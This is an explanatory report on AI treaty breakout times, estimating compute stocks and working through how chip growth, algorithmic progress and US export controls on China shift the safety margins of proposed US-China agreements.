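# Shifting breakout times and the durability of international AI agreements

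## What breakout time is and why an AI agreement depends on it

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would be a promise between states not to build certain AI systems, or not to build them yet. The best-known proposals start with the United States and China, which lead the field, and aim to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Neither government would rely on the other's word, so each would want to know that it would have time to notice a violation and respond. The usual starting point for judging this is breakout time, a term from nuclear policy, where it normally means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

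### Why the limits fall on chips

Better algorithms and more computing both drive AI progress, but an inspector can do far more about the computing. Chips are physical goods and very few firms can make good ones, while a person can memorise a new algorithm and walk out with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its November 2025 *Summary* of a draft treaty, names the bottlenecks: the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. In the full version of that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that AI chips are expensive and specialised and that frontier development takes thousands of them. They think these features make checking practical.

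The number of chips also determines how long training takes. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. Sixteen of them running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Ten thousand would need a little over a day. So a cap (an agreed limit on chips, computing capacity or the size of training runs) is largely a rule about how long training takes.

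Algorithms and data improve, though, and Scher and colleagues accept that a given amount of computing can train a much more capable model from one year to the next. A cap that prevents a dangerous system in the year of signing may not prevent one ten years later.

### Breakout time, response time and the margin between them

In an AI agreement, a breakout is an open or secret breach aimed at gaining a prohibited capability. *Breakout time* is the time from a party's decision to breach until it has that capability. *Response time* is the time its rival needs to detect the breakout and act effectively against it. A party's *breakout margin* is its breakout time minus its rival's response time. If the margin is zero or negative, the rival cannot act effectively before the party has the capability.

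A burglar with a good drill needs 40 minutes to open a jeweller's safe. The alarm goes off five minutes after the drilling starts and the police take another 20 to arrive, so the response time is 25 minutes and the margin is 15. If a better drill then comes on the market and cuts the burglar's time to 20 minutes, the margin falls to minus five, even though the safe is as thick and the police are as quick as before.

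In an agreement between two states, each must guard against a violation by the other and could also commit one itself. There are therefore two safety margins, one for each state, and they may differ. Relative breakout time is how the two states' breakout times compare.

The phrase "act effectively" in these definitions is hard to make precise because the possible responses work at very different speeds. Under MIRI's draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the treaty's governing council confirms the violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. In an extreme case, states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the offending facility. Sanctions that take two years to work are not much use against a breakout that takes one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy on fast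 responses. They describe a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and they consider such sabotage relatively easy. If they are right, response times could be short. A drafter who relies on slower, more peaceful measures needs a longer breakout time to get the same margin.

If a state announces that it is leaving the agreement and starts training the next morning, its rival needs no time to detect the breach, only time to act.

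### How a fair margin stops being fair

The parties base an agreement's terms on the margins at the time, but the inputs to those margins keep changing. Governments rewrite export rules, domestic chip factories improve, old chips wear out, and states outside the agreement catch up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

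Suppose two states would each need 12 months to break out and five months to detect and answer the other's breakout. Both margins are seven months, and both states sign an agreement. Four years later, new chip factories have cut one state's breakout time to four months. Its margin is now minus one month, so the other state is unprotected, even though nobody has cheated and every inspection report is clean.

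The state that ends up exposed could probably foresee this. It is the declining party, meaning that both sides expect its bargaining power to shrink, and its options are better early than late. It can refuse to sign, or it can sign and then take preventive action, which means leaving, breaking out or using force now to avoid a weaker position later. The rising party may sincerely promise to keep to the agreement, but no court can enforce that promise once that party is the stronger one. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep its terms later.

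Researchers in this field consider the use of force a real possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that is meant to be preventive. MIRI expects that states that take superintelligence seriously may attack projects abroad, and it offers its treaty partly as an alternative to such attacks.

Many shifts are still harmless. A margin can shrink for years and stay well above zero, and a state that leaves early gives up whatever the agreement was worth to it. The risk depends on how far and how soon the margin is likely to move, and on whether the declining party believes the forecast.

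### Two proposals: the MIRI draft and Plan A

MIRI is a nonprofit in California whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its draft agreement is close to a full halt. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would start well below the scale companies were then using. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

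To make the thresholds checkable, states would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of about that size. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory onward. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and training spread over many sites. These restrictions are sensible because an advance in any of these areas would let a cheat break out faster with the same hardware.

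At first, the United States and China would govern the agreement together and make decisions unanimously. Scher and colleagues think the design would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

The second proposal, Plan A, lets AI development continue under joint supervision. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026. In *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its *First look* at the plan, Axios calls the bargain between the two countries a "verified slowdown."

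Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is the most useful short account of the plan. The blogger wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself in the post. Under the plan, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move all the chips into data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare. Existing companies keep training models in these centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on making more advanced AI safe.

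In Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state that hid the other 1.5% and devoted them to a dangerous military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A breakout time that long leaves ample time for almost any response, but the parties still have to get what they want from the agreement before the decade or so runs out. Better chips and algorithms also limit how long an agreement can last, as Astral Codex Ten notes. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding the means to do it, and an agreement between states that do not trust each other is no longer possible.

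Declared chips offer another route to breakout, and Tom Davidson thinks they are a bigger worry than hidden ones. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he objects that the plan lets computing capacity build up throughout the 2030s. The plan also has companies publish their new algorithms, after which an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could start using the banned techniques almost at once. Davidson thinks a single project might then reach superintelligence within a week, and that more and more companies and countries would be able to try. The same agreement could thus have a breakout time of over ten years by one route and about a week by the other, which is too short for any sanction or inspection to work.

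People close to the plan take the point seriously. A follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, suggests a version that would restrain capabilities mainly by limiting computing power rather than algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. One of the plan's writers says in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* that the collapse of the deal is a bigger and more underrated danger than a covert project.

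Both proposals would also shift the balance between the United States and China as soon as they were signed. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. The AI Futures Project finds it plausible that China would consent, partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The United States would be giving up an advantage in exchange for safety, and how attractive American officials find that trade depends considerably on how valuable they expect the lead to be in five or ten years without a deal.

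### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Diplomacy is still far from either proposal. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, counted the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

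In September, after Xi's state visit, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just for the technology MIRI wants to ban. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" instead. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel may help with accidents, but it does little for response time in a breakout, since a state that is cheating will not report it.

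The American side kept chip export controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to a report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

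Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what either country builds. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. This changed one of the main inputs to any future breakout margin, which the leaders' agreement did not address.

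A wider group met in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies signed what the French presidency calls the Paris Call (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories include France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. The companies promise mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training, and support for independent evaluation where appropriate. All signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. The text gives no figure for chips or training runs and sets no deadline. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

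No binding international limit on AI development appears to exist as of early December 2026. MIRI sketches a path towards such a limit. The two powers would first make a joint promise about misuse and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their hardware and give notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate verifiable limits. The September channel belongs to the middle stage but lacks the disclosures about hardware and training that a rival would need to estimate a breakout time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters lists tariffs as the unfinished business.

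## Calculating breakout times and projecting their change

To estimate a rival's breakout time, a government needs five numbers: how long the rival would take to prepare, how much computation the prohibited system requires, how many chips the rival has, how fast each chip can run, and what share of that speed the rival would get in practice. They combine like this:

breakout time = preparation time + required computation ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

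Everything after the plus sign is the length of the training run.

Two hypothetical states have agreed not to build an AI system that takes 3 × 10²⁸ operations to train. State A holds 4 million H100-equivalents and State B holds 1 million. Each unit performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Either state would need 30 days to prepare, and either would need 120 days to detect and respond to the other's breakout. A's chips perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ useful operations a day, so its training run takes 217 days and its breakout time is 247 days. B has a quarter of the chips, so its run takes 868 days and its breakout time is 898 days.

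Subtracting the response time from each state's breakout time gives A a breakout margin of 127 days and B a margin of 778. Each state's safety depends on the other's margin, so B has about four months to spare if A breaks out, and A has more than two years if B does.

### Estimating the inputs

Preparation covers everything between the decision and the first day of training, such as clearing other work off the chips and getting the data and software ready. The 30-day figure applies to chips that already have a building and a power supply. Newly delivered chips can take weeks or months to start work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database. New sites take much longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates 24 months from project approval to running chips for a large American data centre, although OpenAI switched on the first phase of its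 site in Abilene, Texas, after 13. Training in a new secret facility would probably add a year or more to a state's breakout time, but a state that took over its declared data centres might need less than 30 days to prepare.

The required computation is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has built the system yet. The usual method is to extrapolate from known training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that pace, it would take about two and a half years to reach the computation needed for the system in the example, which is 60 times what Grok 4 used.

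That figure is only an assumption, and treaty drafters have chosen very different ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates four proposals that would ban training outright above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Some of the spread reflects deliberate caution, but the choice of figure greatly affects the breakout time. If 10²⁷ operations were enough for a dangerous system, State A could finish the run in about a week, and its breakout time would be 37 days.

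Someone who stole a trained model could skip the training run. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

Speed per chip comes from the manufacturer's specifications, and utilisation adjusts it for the time chips spend waiting for data or out of service after a failure. The example assumes 40% of an H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed in an 8-bit format, which is usually about twice as fast and which many leading developers now use for training. A state that doubled its useful speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit would halve its training time.

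Epoch calls its unit an imperfect proxy. It keeps a separate index for inference, the running of finished models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold on this index in a year, while rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The difference would matter most in a breakout that relied on running many copies of an existing AI.

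Few states could put all their chips on one job. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and split them roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If State A could spare only half its chips, its breakout time would rise from 247 to 464 days. A country's chips are also spread across many sites, and linking distant sites into one run usually slows the run somewhat.

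### How many chips there are, and how many are in China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten give the underlying figures as 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other or unknown owners. These "chips" must be H100-equivalents, since Epoch puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

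The world figure is already out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July the largest sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though the 12 million may include sites still under construction.

Epoch bases its chip counts mainly on company revenues, prices and analysts' estimates, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. It counts chips when they are delivered, even if they have not been switched on, and does not subtract retired chips.

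China's share is even less certain, because the 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. Under the example's other assumptions, 1.12 million H100-equivalents would mean a breakout time of 805 days. Adding the median estimate for smuggling cuts this to 518 days, while the low estimate gives 646 days and the high estimate 349. A rival that knew every other input exactly could therefore still misjudge the breakout time by most of a year.

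Other methods don't settle how much computing power China has. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* infers the total from demand, which requires guessing what share of China's chips is in use at any moment, in this case 10 to 30%. Each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

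Counting chips would mislead in the other direction, by overstating China's computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch data reported by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*.

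The location of chips probably matters more for breakout than who owns them. A government can seize foreign-owned chips on its own soil, but if its companies rent chips abroad, the host country can cut off their access.

### Projecting the times forward

Now suppose the agreement freezes State A's stock while State B's doubles every year, perhaps because B has better access to imports or more factories of its own. The world's rated capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so doubling is not an extreme assumption. A's breakout time stays at 247 days and its margin at 127.

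| Years after signing | B's stock (million H100-equivalents) | B's breakout time (days) | B's time ÷ A's time | B's margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 898 | 3.6 | 778 |
| 1 | 2 | 464 | 1.9 | 344 |
| 2 | 4 | 247 | 1.0 | 127 |
| 3 | 8 | 139 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 0.3 | −36 |

The ratio of the two times shows which state would break out first if the agreement collapsed. By that measure, the turning point is year two, when B catches up with A, and politicians in State A would surely notice. Yet A still has 127 days to spare that year, as much protection as B has had since signing. A can still respond before B finishes in year three, when B could break out in little more than half the time A would need, and A loses its protection only in year four.

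The size of the yearly drop in breakout time is a poor guide to danger. B's first doubling shortens its breakout time by 434 days without immediately harming A, while the fourth makes the margin negative even though it shortens breakout time by only 54 days.

Response time has no effect on the ratio, but it can determine whether A is safe. If A could cut its response time from 120 days to 60, it would still have a margin of 24 days in year four. If it could respond in under 30 days, it would be safe however many chips B had, because B needs 30 days just to prepare. A drafter who can't stop the other side's chip stock from growing can therefore still keep A's position safe for longer by speeding up detection and response.

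### Algorithmic progress shortens both times

Breakout times can fall even when nobody adds chips, because algorithms keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that estimates from several sources differ by an order of magnitude. One current estimate in that paper is that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

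At the slow end of Barnett's range, the number of operations the system needs falls threefold each year, from 3 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁸ after the first. If both states' stocks are frozen, A's breakout time falls from 247 to 102 days in that year, which is already below B's response time of 120 days. B's breakout time falls from 898 days to 319 after one year, 126 after two and 62 after three. B therefore loses its protection within a year and A loses its own in the third, even though both sides have kept the freeze perfectly. A remains the faster state throughout, so anyone watching only which state is faster would miss the danger.

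If the requirement halves every 8.4 months, A's breakout time reaches 120 days after about 11 months. The rate is uncertain enough that this could take 18 months at the slow end of that interval or 6 at the fast end. If B's stock also doubles each year and the requirement falls threefold, A loses its protection after about 15 months, compared with more than three years from the growth in chips alone.

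Past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured improvement in efficiency came from growing computing budgets, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. If so, a freeze on chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and a state with few chips would gain less from new methods than a state with many.

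AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect. Tadepalli models a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with fixed computing and a fixed number of human researchers, roughly the situation under a freeze. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether it occurs. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could be a bottleneck. Still, a forecast that assumes a constant rate of improvement for ten years is hard to defend.

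Over a longer period, progress also makes small hidden clusters dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can find most unconcealed facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that inspectors could not rule out concealed ones of 10,000 to 100,000. At signing, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need almost 24 years to train the example's system, so it would pose little risk. After five years of threefold annual progress, it would need 36 days. Response time might also lengthen, since smaller sites are harder to find.

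Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and expects that, if unchecked, it will eventually make limits on computing unworkable. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent that, but they are much harder to verify than limits on hardware.

### Common errors

Counting existing chips but not idle factories can overestimate breakout time. Suppose State B has shut down a plant that could make 5,000 H100-equivalents a day. If B restarts the plant on the day it decides to break out, and every new chip joins the training run immediately, its breakout time at signing is about 430 days, rather than the 898 days calculated without the plant. Installation delays would make this difference smaller.

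Another mistake is to use the chips' peak speed, which makes breakout times look too short. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, State A seems to have a breakout time of 117 days and a margin of minus three days, so State B might panic even though A really needs 247 days. Underestimating utilisation has the opposite effect and makes a dangerous rival look slow. It is safer to calculate the margin with both a low and a high value for utilisation and see whether its sign changes.

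People also treat an estimate for one date as permanent. Epoch AI counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and about 20 million by April. Quarterly additions to that stock have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even the estimate of 898 days for State B at signing assumes that B never uses chips it acquires later. If B waited a year for its stock to double and then broke out, it would finish 829 days after signing, sooner than if it had started at once with only its existing chips.

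## How export controls move the margin

How fast State B's stock grows depends partly on what other countries will sell it. For the best AI chips, that is largely up to the US government, because American companies design them and need a licence to export them to China. Rules on renting chips matter too, since a Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia without importing any.

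Suppose State A lets its companies sell 500,000 H100-equivalents to State B, which already has 1 million. Once the new chips are running, B's training run takes 579 days instead of 868, and its breakout time falls from 898 days to 609. A is still well protected, but approving the sale has cut its safety margin by more than nine months.

The same sale would hardly matter if B already had 8 million chips, because it would shorten B's breakout time by only six days. The sale matters more when algorithmic progress is shrinking the margin. If the required computation falls threefold each year and both chip stocks otherwise stay constant, A loses its protection about 25 months after signing without the sale, and after about 20 months with it.

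### From the H100 ban to the H20, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, with a rule that barred Nvidia's A100 and H100. The rule covered only chips that met all of several conditions, so Nvidia made two versions that didn't, the A800 and H800. These were basically the same chips with slower data connections, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). BIS closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. In 2024 BIS extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

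In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS set out worldwide licensing rules in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, and it introduced the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. It would have limited each middle-tier country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

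The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Anyone who had projected China's chip stock in May under the rules then in force would have had to redo the projection by August.

### The H200 and China's own limits

In December 2025 the administration moved to allow exports of a far better chip, the H200, which matches the H100's rated speed and has more memory. The chips were to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

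BIS wrote the new policy into its regulations on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The rule covers chips up to about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount delivered to American customers, so the ceiling rises with American sales.

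Companies then asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made public in November. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

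Very few of these chips had arrived by the summer. The entries in the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

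China was a large part of the reason, because it refused most H200 deliveries. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. In August, China allowed some deliveries under its own import licences, granted case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

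Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 chips. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, although it had American approval.

The numbers of chips applied for, approved and delivered imply very different breakout times. The table adds each number to the 1 million chips State B has at signing and counts every chip as one H100-equivalent.

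| Chips added to State B's stock | Where the number comes from | B's breakout time (days) | Reduction (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Rough estimate of Nvidia's third-quarter sales to China | 834 | 64 |
| 500,000 | The example above | 609 | 289 |
| 879,000 | US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 492 | 406 |
| 3.4 million | Applications in the same period | 227 | 671 |

If State B had received everything in the last row, it would have had more chips than State A and a shorter breakout time. A forecaster who treated approvals as deliveries would have been wrong by about a year.

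### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or about 760 H100s by Rhodium's conversion. Linked data centres count together.

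The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of the 2025 framework. The public can comment until 19 January, two months after the rule took effect.

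BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. It makes American policy harder to predict, since someone watching only BIS would have missed where the decision was made.

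Nobody seems to have published a range for how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened outside China. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 1.5 to 2.1 million of them, more than the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. The comparison is very loose, because newer chips give more computing per dollar and some of the lost sales would have been unrelated to China. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot learn how China uses computing without a measure such as requiring cloud companies to identify their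 customers.

Rented chips are less useful in a breakout than owned ones because access to them can be cut off. Suppose State B rents the extra 500,000 chips in a third country instead of buying them. If A never notices the breach, B's breakout time is 609 days whether it rents or buys. If A detects the breach and gets the chips cut off on day 120, B has had only 90 days of training on them, and its breakout time is 853 days. Renting then shortens B's breakout time by 45 days, compared with 289 days if B had bought the chips.

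If breakout time is the only concern, it therefore makes more sense for State A to let B rent chips than to sell them to B, provided that A can detect a breach and the host country cooperates. The United States spent most of 2026 approving sales and then restricted renting. It has other reasons to restrict renting, since rented chips help Chinese companies build better models even when no one is breaching an agreement.

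### Smuggling

The smuggling estimate used earlier for China's breakout time comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, roughly matches what indictments and investigative journalism already document. The rest of the range, up to 1.6 million, is an inference about undetected smuggling. An earlier paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), an announcement by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

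In customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though such gaps can have other causes.

Prosecutions show how slowly the authorities detect chip smuggling. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two people in California over shipments to China that had allegedly begun in October 2022, the month of the first controls. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that investigators pieced both cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips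 had left. The running example's assumption that a state can detect and respond to a breakout in 120 days looks optimistic for smuggled chips.

More enforcement might help. CNAS (2025) found that the BIS enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on far more work.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of export controls think the controls keep China short of computing power for as long as they last. Critics think the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, after which they will have little effect.

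Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but some of its evidence is strong. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of computing power, which they blame on the controls, is a main constraint. Anthropic also points out that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls can't have caused them. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes and stops Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models to copy them.

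Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Congress a more mixed assessment (Chan 2026). He agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, and that China's efforts to make chips go back decades. But he thinks American restrictions since the first Trump administration greatly accelerated those efforts. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. Chinese AI companies now work closely with Chinese chipmakers, and their best models trail the American ones by only several months or a little more.

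The 41% and the 4% are compatible because Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market rises when Nvidia is not allowed to sell there, even if their output barely grows. Market share is therefore weak evidence that China is replacing the computing power it lost, and total output matters more for breakout time.

The H200 case is more awkward for both supporters and opponents of export controls. Some opponents, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should not concede the Chinese market. When the United States offered to sell H200s, Beijing turned most of them away, so China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer seems to depend on American restrictions. For the same reason, American controls may not always be what limits China's stock of chips.

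Controls may also change how much computation a dangerous system requires. Chan describes how Chinese companies, short of chips, work hard on efficient methods and often publish them. A published method shortens breakout times everywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing, so the country with more chips will also find more such algorithms.

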